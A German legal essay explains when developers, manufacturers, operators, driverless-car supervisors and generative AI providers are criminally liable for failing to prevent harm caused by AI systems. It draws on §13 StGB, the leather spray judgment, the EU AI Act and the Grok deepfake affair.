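# Garantenstellung: German criminal liability for failing to prevent harm by AI systems

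## What §13 of the Criminal Code requires before a failure to act is a crime

A guarantor position (Garantenstellung) is the relationship or circumstance that makes a person answerable, under German criminal law, for failing to prevent a harm. Most people who stand by while harm occurs commit a minor offence or none, but under §13 of the Criminal Code (Strafgesetzbuch, StGB) a guarantor (Garant) can be guilty of the same offence as someone who caused the harm by acting, such as killing or bodily injury. Most cases concern drownings, road accidents and violence between people who know each other, but German scholars now apply the rule to those who develop, make, operate or supervise AI systems.

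Suppose a company sells a warehouse robot controlled by a learning system. The head of product safety reads reports that the robot's arm has swung out and broken workers' bones. She orders no warning, update or recall, and a month later the arm breaks another worker's wrist. Because she did not strike the worker herself, whether she has committed bodily injury depends largely on whether she was a guarantor.

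If she was not a guarantor, prosecutors have little to use except §323c, the general duty to assist. It binds everyone, but only when an accident, a common danger or an emergency makes help necessary, and only as far as they can reasonably be expected to help. The maximum penalty is one year in prison, whether or not the victim dies, because the offence is the failure to help. A guarantor who deliberately lets someone die is guilty of intentional killing, which normally carries at least five years (§212).

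The gap mattered in *Strafverfahren wegen Beteiligung am versuchten Tötungsdelikt* (2023), a judgment of the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH), Germany's highest criminal court. In a workers' flat in Hamburg, one man beat another bloody, then threatened to do the same to a flatmate unless he knelt on the victim for a photograph. The flatmate complied. Far worse beatings followed. The flatmate went out for alcohol, came back and did nothing for the victim, who survived only because someone from a nearby lodging raised the alarm. The regional court gave the flatmate ten months for failing to assist. The BGH set that aside and ordered a new trial because the flatmate might have become a guarantor for the victim's life by joining in, and the regional court should therefore have considered attempted killing by omission.

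German lawyers call §323c a proper omission offence (echtes Unterlassungsdelikt) because the provision itself describes a failure to act. Killing by letting someone die is an improper omission offence (unechtes Unterlassungsdelikt). People normally commit homicide by acting, and the duty to act comes from §13 alone, as Roland Hefendehl explains in *Das vorsätzliche Unterlassungsdelikt (Teil 1)*.

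Under §13(1), a person who fails to prevent a result that forms part of an offence is liable only if they are legally responsible for ensuring that the result does not occur and the omission is equivalent to committing the offence by a positive act. The court may reduce the sentence under §13(2). If it does, the fixed scale in §49(1) lowers the maximum prison term by a quarter and a minimum of five years to two. The usual reason for allowing a reduction, given in Hefendehl's *Das vorsätzliche Unterlassungsdelikt (Teil 2)*, is that carrying out a crime takes more criminal energy than watching events run their course.

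An omission counts as committed both where the person had to act and where the harm occurs (§9(1)). German law can therefore apply to a developer abroad who ignores a known defect if the injury happens in Germany.

### The steps of the test

Heinrich (2025) and Hefendehl list much the same elements in slightly different orders. The harm must have occurred; otherwise there is at most an attempt. The accused must have failed to do what the situation required, meaning the act most likely to avert the harm. The accused must also have been physically able to do it. In Hefendehl's example, someone walking in Freiburg cannot rescue a man who falls into the Rhine at Mannheim.

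The next requirement is hypothetical causation (Quasi-Kausalität). The court asks whether the missing act would have prevented the harm with a probability bordering on certainty, whereas for an act it asks whether the harm would have happened without it. The harm must also result from the breach of duty itself, not merely coincide with it.

The guarantor position distinguishes the head of product safety from a journalist who has read the same accident reports. The second condition in §13(1), the correspondence requirement, adds nothing for offences that consist simply in bringing about a result, such as killing or injuring. It matters where the statute describes a particular manner of acting. Murder (§211), for instance, can require that the killing be cruel or perfidious, and the omission must then be cruel or perfidious too.

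Intent means choosing not to act while knowing the relevant facts and knowing that one could avert the harm. The person need not want the harm to happen. In the Hamburg case, the BGH asked whether the flatmate had foreseen that the victim might die and accepted it.

A defendant can be mistaken about the facts that make him a guarantor or about the duty itself. Hefendehl gives the example of a father who watches his son drown. The father lacks intent to kill as a guarantor if he does not recognise his son. If he recognises him but believes that a father owes nothing to a grown-up child, he has misjudged the law, and that excuses him only if he could not have avoided the error. A manager who knows about the injuries but thinks that responsibility ended with the sale would also be misjudging the law.

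Where intent is missing, negligence may suffice for certain offences.

The last requirement is that the accused could reasonably be expected to act. Heinrich places this among the elements of the offence, while Hefendehl, with the BGH and most scholars, treats it as a question of guilt. On either view, it rarely helps the accused. Serious danger to the rescuer can excuse inaction, but fear of prosecution cannot if the prosecution would concern the conduct that endangered the victim. A manager therefore could not justify silence by pointing out that a recall would expose her own earlier carelessness.

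### Who is a guarantor

A protective guarantor (Beschützergarant) must protect a particular person or interest against dangers from any source. A supervisory guarantor (Überwachergarant) must keep a particular source of danger from harming anyone.

Protective duties arise most obviously within families. Some are based on statute, such as parents' duty under the Civil Code to care for their children. A mother must therefore pull her toddler out of a pond even if someone else left the gate open. Spouses are guarantors for each other because of their close relationship; sharing a flat is not enough by itself. The BGH accepts that the duty between spouses can end when one of them moves out with the serious intention of not resuming the marriage.

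Other people acquire the duty by actually taking over a task, and it extends only as far as that task. *Übersicht Garantenstellung*, a study sheet, lists the doctor, the mountain guide, the surfing instructor and the babysitter. A babysitter who has taken over a child's care must still look after the child even if the contract turns out to be void.

A person who controls a source of danger has a duty to supervise it. A tenant who has taken over gritting an icy path must keep passers-by from slipping on it, and a driver who borrows a car must make sure it is safe for others. According to Hefendehl, this duty does not depend on earlier wrongdoing. Parents must also supervise their minor children and, on the prevailing view, the head of a business must supervise its staff to prevent crimes connected with the business.

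The remaining source of a duty to act is prior dangerous conduct (Ingerenz). A motorist who carelessly knocks down a cyclist must call an ambulance. If he drives on and the cyclist bleeds to death, he may have killed by omission.

The division into two kinds is fairly recent. Nineteenth-century lawyers looked for a formal source of the duty, at first statute or contract. They later added prior dangerous conduct, and then close personal relationships. From the Nazi period onwards, courts also accepted merely moral duties, which widened liability. The legislature tried to stop this in 1975 with the present §13, which requires a *legal* responsibility. The objection to the old list is that it gives possible sources of a duty without explaining why any of them should make a bystander guilty of homicide. Armin Kaufmann's functional division of 1959 instead classifies guarantors by what they are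 there to do, which makes the reach of a duty much clearer. For example, a lifeguard must protect swimmers from every danger in the pool, while a dog's owner is responsible only for dangers from the dog.

Hefendehl thinks that the functional division, like the old list, sorts guarantors without showing who is one. He prefers a criterion of the legal scholar Bernd Schünemann, control over the reason for the result. A person may control an essential cause of the harm or, like a babysitter, the victim's helplessness. People who commit crimes by acting also control what happens, so the criterion explains why the law may treat failing to act like acting. The functional division is still widespread.

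### Whether the earlier conduct must have been unlawful

Prior dangerous conduct is the most disputed source of a guarantor's duty, and the dispute usually concerns self-defence. In a teaching case, FU Berlin's *Unterlassen Fall 2*, A dodges an attacker's punch and hits back. The attacker loses his balance, falls into a pond and cannot swim. A, a good swimmer, walks off, saying he does not help robbers, and the man drowns. Because A could have saved him, A's liability for killing depends on whether his blow, though lawful, made him a guarantor for his attacker's life.

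In older decisions, the BGH asked only whether someone had caused the danger, and a number of scholars still defend that view. Heinrich (2024) collects their arguments. They argue that because the law allows a defender no more force than necessary, it would be strange to let him leave the beaten attacker to die. The attacker, in their view, still has the law's protection once the attack is over. They also argue that people feel responsible for dangers they have created, whether or not they broke a rule in doing so.

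Since the 1970s the BGH has required the earlier conduct to be objectively wrongful, and most scholars agree. On their view, A may be guilty of failing to assist but not of killing. Otherwise A, who was defending the law as well as himself, would owe the robber more than a passer-by who saw it all would. The robber would also have forced this heavier duty on him by attacking. More generally, it seems contradictory to permit conduct and then base stricter liability on it. Critics reply that this view treats the attacker as having forfeited his protection, an idea foreign to the law of self-defence.

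The comparison with the passer-by is persuasive largely because the attacker brought the danger on himself, whereas a worker injured by a machine has not attacked anyone. Some scholars therefore hold that creating any danger is enough to give rise to a duty to act, except in cases of self-defence. Others require the earlier conduct to have been wrongful, but make an exception for justifications such as necessity (§34), where the endangered person is usually not responsible for the situation. The choice matters a good deal for products, because a company that tests a machine properly before selling it has done nothing unlawful at that point.

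A minority, including Schünemann in his earlier work, would abolish this source of duty. They consider it too vague to satisfy the constitutional rule that criminal statutes must be definite, and they point out that someone who has set events in motion may no longer control them. The usual answer is that the law cannot sensibly forbid people to create a danger but allow them to stand by as it unfolds.

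The courts have partly defined wrongfulness. The BGH (2000) required a breach that causes a near danger of the specific result. The rule broken must also exist to protect the interest at stake. If a householder chasing a burglar falls down the stairs, the theft does not make the burglar a guarantor, because the ban on stealing is not meant to prevent falls. Guilt is not required, so in the Hamburg case the flatmate's participation would have remained wrongful even if the threat had excused it. *Garant(iert) entschuldigt?* (2024), a famos case note on the judgment, includes this principle in its headnotes.

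Other decisions apply the requirement loosely. One driver hit a cyclist at about 120 km/h where the limit was 100, and left him bleeding. Since the collision might have been unavoidable even at 100, the driver was not guilty of negligent killing. The BGH nevertheless held that his speeding made him a guarantor, and found attempted killing by omission. Most scholars object that a breach which made no provable difference should not create such a serious duty. The BGH's 1990 leather spray judgment, on a harmful consumer product, met a similar objection because the court treated the sale as wrongful based on dangers that emerged only later.

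### Acting or omitting

These requirements apply only to omissions, so someone who causes harm by acting can be liable without a guarantor position. Many cases involve both an act and an omission, as when a cyclist rides at night without a light and hits a pedestrian, or a factory owner hands out goat hair that nobody has disinfected and several workers die. Courts classify such cases by asking where the weight of the blame lies (Schwerpunkt der Vorwerfbarkeit), taking account of the social meaning of the conduct. In both examples the weight of the blame lies on the act, even though riding and handing out the hair were dangerous only because of an omission.

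Hefendehl reports that critics find this formula vague, and also circular, because one can hardly say where the blame lies before deciding what the person is to blame for. Under a rival theory, the test is whether the accused put energy into causing the harm or merely failed to put energy into stopping it. Both approaches give the same result in the cyclist and goat hair cases.

When an act and an omission are equally blameworthy, Heinrich's rule is to assume an act. But if a negligent act is followed by an intentional omission, the omission still counts separately. Product cases often follow this pattern, as when a company sells something carelessly, learns of the danger and then decides to keep quiet. If the robot company goes on selling the same model after the reports come in, the new sales are acts. Liability for the robots already in customers' warehouses requires §13.

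### Companies, machines and negligence

Only natural persons can commit offences under the StGB. Punishment rests on personal guilt (§46(1)), which neither a company nor an AI system can bear under current law. The authorities can fine a company under §30 of the Regulatory Offences Act (Ordnungswidrigkeitengesetz) when one of its leading people commits an offence that breaches the company's duties or enriches it. This fine is not a criminal conviction, which requires an individual who was a guarantor and meets every other element of the test.

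Negligence is punishable only where a provision expressly includes it (§15). The code punishes negligent killing with up to five years in prison (§222) and negligent bodily injury with up to three (§229). Prosecutors pursue negligent injury only if the victim requests it or they see a special public interest (§230). The ordinary offences of damaging property and defamation have no negligent form, so a person who carelessly fails to stop an AI system from wrecking equipment or spreading falsehoods about someone commits neither offence.

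## The duties of manufacturers and developers after an AI product is on the market

The leading German decision on a manufacturer's failure to recall a dangerous product is the BGH's *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990). Five men appealed against their convictions by the regional court in Mainz over a spray for shoes and leather clothing that made its users ill. The case was criminal and the convictions concerned only injuries, although *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (Kızılırmak, 2025) describes it as primarily civil and mentions deaths.

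The first reports reached the manufacturer in late autumn 1980. Users coughed, struggled to breathe and ran fevers, and doctors usually found fluid in their lungs. Many went to hospital, some into intensive care, though most recovered completely. The company examined returned cans and found no manufacturing fault. It reversed a recent increase in the silicone oil, then removed the oil, then went back to an earlier supplier of resins, but the reports kept coming. In mid-April 1981 it stopped making and selling some of the sprays, but resumed a few days later when its own laboratory found nothing.

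On 12 May 1981 the managing directors held a special meeting solely to discuss the injuries. The head of the central laboratory told them that the tests so far had shown no sign of toxicity and gave no reason for a recall. He proposed outside tests and better warnings on the cans. The directors agreed, and decided to consider a sales stop, a recall or a warning campaign only if further tests revealed a genuine fault or a demonstrable risk to consumers. The heads of two sales subsidiaries learned of the decision afterwards and adopted it. More people fell ill, and the recall began only on 20 September 1983, after the federal health office and a federal ministry had intervened. When the case reached the BGH, nobody had yet identified the harmful substance.

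Two directors of the manufacturer received suspended prison sentences of eighteen months and fines. The head of one subsidiary received a suspended prison sentence of one year and a fine, and the head of the other received only a fine. The BGH upheld these four convictions, correcting only how the regional court had counted the offences. It acquitted the head of the laboratory, whom the regional court had convicted of aiding the others by advising them badly.

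The convictions covered 42 injuries. Ten came from cans that the companies had made or sold after the meeting. The court treated these as injuries caused by positive act, because a company's production and sales count as its directors' own conduct. In the other 32 cases, the can had already left for the shops but had not yet reached a customer. The directors' only fault in those cases was failing to recall it, so they were liable only if they were guarantors. Four of the 32 injuries happened before the meeting, and the directors were guilty of negligence for those. The courts found intent for the 28 later ones.

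### Why a manufacturer is still a guarantor after the sale

The regional court had based the duty on the product monitoring duty (Produktbeobachtungspflicht) in civil law, which requires a manufacturer to watch for dangers that appear after a sale and respond to them. The BGH thought this approach had much in its favour but warned against adopting rules designed for compensation without examining them, and it did not decide the point. It instead based the duty on the directors' prior dangerous conduct. They had endangered users by selling the sprays, and had done so wrongfully because the law generally forbids people to create dangers to others' health and a consumer goods statute specifically banned the sale of articles whose composition could damage health in normal use.

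One director objected that nobody could have called the sales careless before the meeting. The court replied that the sales did not have to be careless. It was enough that the resulting danger was legally disapproved, and personal blame mattered only when the directors failed to act on what they knew. Ibold (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht*, reports that scholars have almost unanimously criticised this reasoning. They argue that if the danger was unforeseeable at the time of sale, the sale broke no duty, and a court that requires wrongful conduct should have found no guarantor position. Some scholars who approve of the result drop the requirement of wrongful conduct and accept risky conduct as enough.

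The court's reasoning is stronger where it relies on the statute, because a company can break a ban on harmful goods without being careless. The general prohibition on creating dangers is much weaker support, since it makes almost any sale wrongful in hindsight if someone is hurt.

Other scholars base the duty on control over a source of danger. The Aachen regional court did the same in 1970 in the proceedings over Contergan, the thalidomide drug that caused birth defects. It reasoned that every medicine has side effects, so a company that sells one creates a source of danger and must prevent the resulting harm. This approach is difficult to apply because the manufacturer no longer has the product. Bernd Schünemann, who developed the control criterion, at first concluded that the guarantor position ends when the goods leave the company. He argued that the manufacturer then has no legal power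 over them and is no closer to the danger than anyone else.

The BGH disagreed. A company that produces for consumers controls the product's route to the customer as well as the stock in its warehouse, and what matters is whether it can in fact act. The manufacturer receives the injury reports, and dealers and consumers will take a recall more seriously if it comes from the company that knows the product. Ibold compares this to the "cheapest cost avoider" of economic theory, the person who can prevent a harm with the least effort. But the ability to prevent harm does not by itself make someone a guarantor. A strong swimmer beside a pond is well placed to save a drowning stranger, yet owes only the general assistance required by §323c. The manufacturer's position is different because it also put the dangerous product on the market.

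Schünemann also objected that, on the court's theory, a newly hired manager would have no duty because he had sold nothing, while a retired one would still have a duty. The court answered that a new manager takes over the predecessor's guarantor position on taking the job, and that a retired manager only has to do what is still possible from outside the company. A developer's new head of safety therefore cannot disclaim responsibility for a model because it was released before she arrived.

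Claus Roxin and, in his later work, Schünemann treat the manufacturer as a protective guarantor because a buyer cannot check whether a spray damages the lungs and has to trust the company that made it. This easily explains why the duty continues after the sale, since trust matters most when the product is in use. Schünemann, however, considers this trust justified only for branded goods. Bystanders are a greater problem for the theory, because a pedestrian run over by a driverless car has not bought the product and may not have trusted its manufacturer. Ibold largely avoids this problem by emphasising that people affected by a technical product cannot see how it works and so cannot protect themselves, while the manufacturer knows about its risks.

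Her own account combines these ideas. A company may use its constitutional freedom to take technical risks, but it is then responsible for them, and it only begins to benefit economically when the product is sold. She sees no reason to treat AI differently. This combination seems the most convincing basis for AI because no one has to call a carefully tested system unlawful in retrospect. But it is a scholar's theory, and a court that follows the 1990 judgment would still ask whether putting the system on the market was wrongful.

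### From the first report to a recall

If the head of product safety at the robot company is a guarantor, her duties depend on what the company knows and which measures would work.

The company must first be able to notice injuries. Kızılırmak describes a duty to monitor products actively and continuously, for instance through customer feedback. AI systems make this easier because they usually log their own operations. Ibold notes that this lets the manufacturer keep learning about risks after the sale. A company that receives its robots' logs but never reads them will find it hard to argue that it could not have known about the risks.

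A manufacturer that receives such reports must investigate, but its time to do so is limited. In the leather spray case, the regional court counted only injuries that followed a report of 14 February 1981, which came some months after the first complaints. From then on, research was not enough, because the BGH held that the recall could not wait until chemists had found the cause. Likewise, if a robot clearly keeps hitting people, the developer must issue a warning even if its engineers do not yet understand why the model misjudges distances.

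Following Sabine Gless and Thomas Weigend, Kızılırmak expects the manufacturer to warn consumers when unexpected dangers appear and, if necessary, to recall the product. A warning must reach the people at risk. The new text on the spray cans could not reach people who bought cans already in the shops. An AI manufacturer can often send the warning straight to the machine. But a warning helps only those who can act on it, and a worker who has to stand next to the robot all day gains little from reading that its arm sometimes swings out.

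The manufacturer may therefore have to change the robot by slowing the arm, disabling a function or installing corrected software. An update can reach every user quickly, which affects what can reasonably be required of the manufacturer. In 1990 the BGH weighed consumers' health against the cost of a recall, lost sales and damage to the firm's reputation. It gave priority to health, especially as the sprays made up only 6 to 8 per cent of the manufacturer's turnover. The court suggested that the result might differ if consumers faced only slight harm and a recall could ruin the company. That exception is unlikely to apply when the manufacturer can fix the problem with a cheap update. Releasing an update is also a positive act, so if the new version injures someone, prosecutors do not need to establish a guarantor position.

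If no update removes the danger, the remaining options are to recall the robots or switch them off. The BGH had already upheld the conviction of a food wholesaler's managing director who failed to recall spoiled goods after delivery. In the leather spray case, it added that the duty to recall does not depend on the authorities, so the directors could not rely on the federal health office's view that milder measures were enough.

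A remote shutdown takes effect without the customer's consent, whereas dealers could decide whether to heed a recall of the spray cans. A shutdown can also be dangerous, for example if the system is steering a car. The 1990 judgment does not settle when a manufacturer may or must override its customer. Presumably the manufacturer must choose the safest effective measure, such as an immediate warning and a shutdown once the machine is idle.

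### Systems that keep learning

Some AI systems keep learning in use, so the behaviour that injures someone may not have existed when the manufacturer sold the system. This protects the manufacturer against a charge over the sale, but not against a charge over failing to act in the months after the first reports, when the danger was known.

It is less certain whether such a system gives rise to a guarantor position at all. The BGH made an allowance for outliers (Ausreißer), the isolated defects that even sound mass production cannot entirely avoid. These may fall within permissible risk (erlaubtes Risiko), the level of danger that the law tolerates in a useful activity if people take reasonable precautions. The sprays caused too many injuries to qualify. A fault in a model that runs on ten thousand robots is hardly an outlier either, since every copy has it. Faulty behaviour that one robot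 has learned in one warehouse seems much closer to an outlier, at least until a second robot develops a similar fault.

Ibold accepts that a manufacturer also knows less about a system that learns, and about foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that customers can put to many different uses. But she thinks the manufacturer remains in control, because it chose the learning algorithm and the training data, can read the logs, and can change the system's rules with an update. The maker of a leather spray had less influence over a can it had sold.

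Drawing on Eric Hilgendorf, Kızılırmak suggests that a manufacturer may have to restrict a system's ability to learn before releasing it. Failing to do so could be negligent if the restriction was feasible and could reasonably be expected. However, Kızılırmak opposes a general rule requiring such restrictions, because customers often buy these systems for their ability to adapt. When users or other companies retrain a system themselves, supervising every modification would be nearly impossible and might hold back useful development. Manufacturers should not be held responsible for harm that they could neither foresee nor control, but they must expect some misuse, just as a desk maker must expect people to sit on desks. The robot company should therefore probably anticipate that customers will push for speed at the expense of safety, but not every way they might do so.

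All of this also applies to pure software. Kızılırmak agrees with another author, Schäfer, that negligent killing and negligent injury apply equally when software alone causes the harm.

### Whether the line between acts and omissions still matters

As machines take over tasks, the people behind them act less. Kızılırmak expects that setting up a system will often be their main act, and that the outcome of disputes will then depend on whether they were guarantors for what the system did later.

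Ibold thinks the distinction between acts and omissions is unnecessary in product cases. It makes no difference to the person harmed whether a programmer wrote a faulty rule or a developer failed to test the rules a system learned for itself. Similarly, when a robot replaces a factory worker, the worker's duty to do the job properly can become a duty to step in when the robot fails. She concludes that the guarantor duty and the duty of care in negligence have the same content. Joachim Vogel disputes this as a general rule, but accepts it where someone must keep their own organisation from endangering others, as a manufacturer must.

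This is a persuasive account of what the manufacturer must do, because the robot needs the same safety measures whether the charge concerns selling it or leaving it in place. But the guarantor position is still needed. §13 requires a basis for the manufacturer's duty in every case of omission, and Ibold herself asks what that basis is. The distinction between act and omission also affects the sentence and the proof of causation.

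### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act imposes duties that closely resemble those of a guarantor. Companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market must collect and analyse data on how the systems perform in use (Article 72). If they have reason to believe that a system breaches the Act, they must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it (Article 20).

Product safety law already includes duties to monitor and recall products, but these duties do not by themselves make anyone a guarantor. Ibold explains that a rule such as §323c StGB can require someone to act without making them answerable for the harm that follows if they don't. Treating the manufacturer as a guarantor needs a separate justification, such as the risk it created or the opacity of the product.

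The AI Act helps define the care that a guarantor owes. Ibold, who worked with the draft of December 2023, would treat its safety requirements as binding on the criminal courts, so that a manufacturer that meets them stays within permissible risk and one that breaches them exceeds it. Some scholars would let courts disregard a rule that is outdated or technically wrong, but she objects that only the legislature can repeal it. The detailed technical standards that specify the Act's requirements have a weaker effect. Following them creates a rebuttable presumption that the manufacturer has met those requirements, but departing from them does not show a breach, because the EU wants to leave room for better solutions.

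Complying with a rule protects a manufacturer from liability only for the kind of risk the rule addresses. Ibold cites a civil case about a zinc spray whose maker had printed the prescribed warning on the can. The warning concerned the propellant gas, so it was no defence against a danger from the zinc product itself. Similarly, a robot company could not defend itself against reports of broken wrists by showing that it had met a cybersecurity rule. Nor could it rely only on tests done before the sale, because the Act requires risk management throughout a system's life.

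The Act may also contribute indirectly to a guarantor position. In 1990 the BGH used the ban in the consumer goods statute to show that selling the sprays was wrongful. A court could use the Act's safety requirements in the same way if a company sold a high-risk system that did not meet them and the breach created the danger. The guarantor position would then rest on the unlawful sale, and the duties to monitor and correct would help determine what the company had to do next.

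These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until then, courts have to determine the required care from general product safety law and, where that law does not settle the question, by weighing a system's dangers against its benefits. The postponement is no defence for a manufacturer that ignores injury reports in the meantime, because its guarantor position never depended on the Act.

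## The duties of operators, human supervisors and providers of hosted AI

A warehouse manager is closer to a dangerous robot than its manufacturer is, and she can switch it off. Because she controls a source of danger, she is a supervisory guarantor. She must protect workers and visitors from the robot's arm, even if the manufacturer is also to blame for the fault.

Her duty extends only as far as her control. She cannot correct the software, but she can fence off the area around the arm, install updates, report near misses and take the robot out of service. Several people may each control part of a system. Gless and Janal (2016), writing about driverless cars, describe an operator who is legally and technically responsible for the control system and keeps its data up to date. This operator could be the carmaker or an independent software company, and the car's owner would still have a role.

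The manager's duty also depends on what she knows. Until something points to a fault, she may usually rely on a machine that the manufacturer has tested and her staff use as instructed. After a near miss, she can no longer rely on it. If she keeps the robot running to get an order out and accepts that someone may be hurt, she acts with intent. If she never looks at the incident reports, she is at most negligent. Ignoring a warning from the machine itself is hard to excuse, but Gless and Whalen-Bridge point out in *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* (2024) that presuming negligence in such cases could hold people with a warning system to a higher standard than people without one.

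Liability for an omission also requires a real chance to intervene. Suppose a worker stands beside a robot with an emergency stop button, and the arm swings out in a third of a second. Nobody can react that fast, so the worker commits no offence by failing to press the button. There is still a duty to act earlier. The manager could have slowed the arm, kept people away from it or left it switched off after the first near miss. Lawyers call it fault in taking on a task (Übernahmeverschulden) when people start something they should know they cannot handle. Gless (2022) discusses this idea under Swiss law for drivers who switch on an assistance system. Switching a machine on is an act, so §13 applies only when the machine is already running and someone who has time to stop it does nothing.

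### Driverless cars under the Road Traffic Act

The Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, StVG) divides the duties for automated cars among several people. Some of these cars still have a driver. At level 3 of the international scale of driving automation, the car drives itself in certain situations and prompts the driver to take over when it reaches its limits, usually with a few seconds' notice. Under §1b, the driver must take over when prompted or when it is obvious that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. A driver who keeps watching a film after the prompt can be liable for a resulting crash. Few drivers use level 3 systems, however. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages), Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering them because of high costs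 and low demand.

Since 2021, §§1d–1l have also allowed cars that need no driver (level 4), but only in operating areas that the authorities have approved. If such a car cannot safely continue, it must enter a "minimal-risk state", for example by stopping at the roadside. A technical supervisor (Technische Aufsicht), who must be a natural person, can approve manoeuvres and switch off the autonomous driving function from outside the car.

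§1f requires the keeper (Halter), usually the company that runs the car, to keep it roadworthy, have its systems serviced regularly and ensure that someone carries out the technical supervision. It also requires the supervisor to approve a manoeuvre the car proposes, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, if the data allow her to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. She must switch off the autonomous function as soon as the car indicates this is necessary. She must also assess the car's reports on its own condition and, if it stops in a minimal-risk state, immediately contact the passengers and take steps to secure the scene.

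The manufacturer must assess the car's risks, show that its electronics and radio links are secure, and offer training to those who operate it. If the manufacturer discovers that someone has tampered with the car, it must inform the authorities and take the necessary measures.

The duties in §1f, like those in the AI Act, do not by themselves make anyone a guarantor. The keeper is a guarantor because they control a source of danger, and the supervisor becomes one by actually taking over part of that control. §1f helps to determine how far the supervisor's duty extends. If she ignores a report that the brakes are failing and the car runs someone over, she can be liable for negligent killing by omission, provided that switching the car off would have saved the victim. Wrongly approving a manoeuvre is an act rather than an omission.

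If the car hits a child who ran into the road and the supervisor received no signal beforehand, she has normally breached no duty. The Act does not require her to watch every journey, and the car must alert her early enough for her to respond. The people running the keeper's business may still be at fault, for instance if they assigned her more cars than one person can handle.

The manufacturer is a guarantor on the same grounds as makers of other products. §1f sets out its duties in more detail, but some breaches have little to do with any particular injury. For example, if a hacker causes a crash, a missing training course does not explain it, though a failure to respond to a known break-in might.

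A 2025 regulation also permits remote driving, in which a person steers the car from elsewhere. A remote driver who steers into a cyclist causes the injury by acting, whereas a technical supervisor's mistakes will often be omissions. In May 2026 the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages found that neither level 3 nor level 4 automation was in significant use in Germany, so courts have had little opportunity to decide how these duties apply in criminal cases.

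### Hospitals and employers

A doctor who treats a patient is a protective guarantor, so she must act on a tumour she can see on the scan even if diagnostic software misses it. An employer whose robots work beside people is in much the same position as the warehouse manager.

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, organisations that use high-risk AI must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign human oversight to competent, trained people with the necessary authority. An organisation that has reason to think the system is dangerous must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Article 14 requires the system's design to let the overseers notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. Once these postponed duties apply, they should help courts decide what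 care an operator owes. They should also make it harder to blame a nurse whom the hospital named as overseer but never allowed to switch the system off.

How far people may trust such systems is still a difficult question. In a chapter on robot-assisted surgery in Gless and Whalen-Bridge's edited volume, Janneke de Snaijer finds that Swiss law holds surgeons responsible for the robot to an unreasonable degree while requiring them to use new technology that improves treatment. German courts would create the same problem if they required surgeons to check every movement of a robot they use because it is more precise than their own hands.

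### When the user commits the offence

An image generator can cause harm while working as its user wishes. In German law, people who act freely are responsible for their own crimes, and others normally need not stop them. For example, a printer who supplies a camera shop is not a guarantor with a duty to prevent harm from what the shop's customers photograph.

There are exceptions, such as those for parents and heads of businesses. People who control dangerous things must also secure them against misuse, so a gun owner has to lock the gun away. In 1982 the BGH applied similar reasoning to homes, holding that a householder need not prevent crimes in the flat unless the flat's particular nature or location makes it a source of danger that helps people commit them.

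*Die strafrechtliche Verantwortlichkeit von Anbietern (innerhalb) sozialer Netzwerke* (Nussbaum, 2025) examines how these ideas apply to social networks. Users post illegal content on their own responsibility, which is a reason not to treat the network's provider as a guarantor. But according to a review of the book, *Maximilian Nussbaum* (Waßmer, 2026), Nussbaum develops criteria for identifying communication spaces that are especially prone to danger.

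The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) further limits the provider's liability in two ways. It protects companies that store users' content if they do not know that it is illegal, or remove it promptly once they do. It also prohibits general duties to monitor users. Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, which Nussbaum favours, a provider loses this protection if it plays an active role and is no longer neutral. A company whose own model made the image seems much less neutral than one that only stores an upload.

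The other limit comes from §13, which requires a result that the guarantor could have prevented. It is unclear whether an illegal post involves such a result, and whether anyone can still prevent it once the post is online. Nussbaum discusses both questions at length.

### Grok and X

In January 2026, users of the platform X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. *Nicht-einvernehmliche sexualisierende Deepfakes strafbar machen* (2026), a proposal for a new offence, puts the number of images at about three million in eleven days. Beck and Nussbaum (2026), in *KI ohne Verantwortung?*, argue that the affair involved more than individual misconduct, because one platform had the power to generate the images, distribute them and design the service. They see it as a test of how far criminal law reaches those who run private infrastructure, including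 Elon Musk as the central decision-maker.

This combination is a good reason for an exception to the rule about other people's free acts. The maker of a drawing program does not see what its customers draw, and an ordinary network receives an image only after someone has made it. A company that both generates images and runs the network can refuse the request, check the result and block publication. The user is guilty because of their free choice, but that choice does not entitle the company to let its own system keep producing illegal images.

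But people can misuse almost any general-purpose tool. If that possibility alone made providers guarantors, they would have to monitor every user, which is hard to reconcile with the DSA. The case for a guarantor position is therefore strongest when a provider knows that its system is producing many illegal images and has an effective way to block them. A provider that released the tool unlawfully could also be a guarantor because of its prior dangerous conduct. According to the National Law Review, the amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties also added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which applies from 2 December 2026. That ban could help prosecutors show in future cases that a release was unlawful.

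A guarantor can be punished only if there is an offence to prevent. For sexualised deepfakes of adults this is often doubtful, because §§184k and 201a StGB, which protect people against certain intimate images, do not cover them (Schmidt 2025, *Expertise zur Kriminalisierung nicht einvernehmlicher sexualisierender Deepfakes*). Some lawyers consider the existing offences sufficient, including insult and the unauthorised distribution of someone's picture. Härtlein (2026), in Universität Würzburg's *Strafrechtliche Erfassung von Deepfakes*, disagrees and discusses a draft by the Federal Ministry of Justice that would punish making or sharing such deepfakes with up to two years in prison. The code already has specific offences for sexual images of children.

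### The Passau study

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines when those responsible for an image model are liable if users generate child sexual abuse images. Two computer scientists wrote the scenarios. Two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars assessed them separately, then resolved their differences in joint meetings. In the basic scenario, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose model and uses it to make realistic images of this kind. The developer built in up-to-date safeguards but has no control over the model after the download. The team then varied eleven main properties, including the model's purpose, its terms of use, its safeguards and whether users could share the results.

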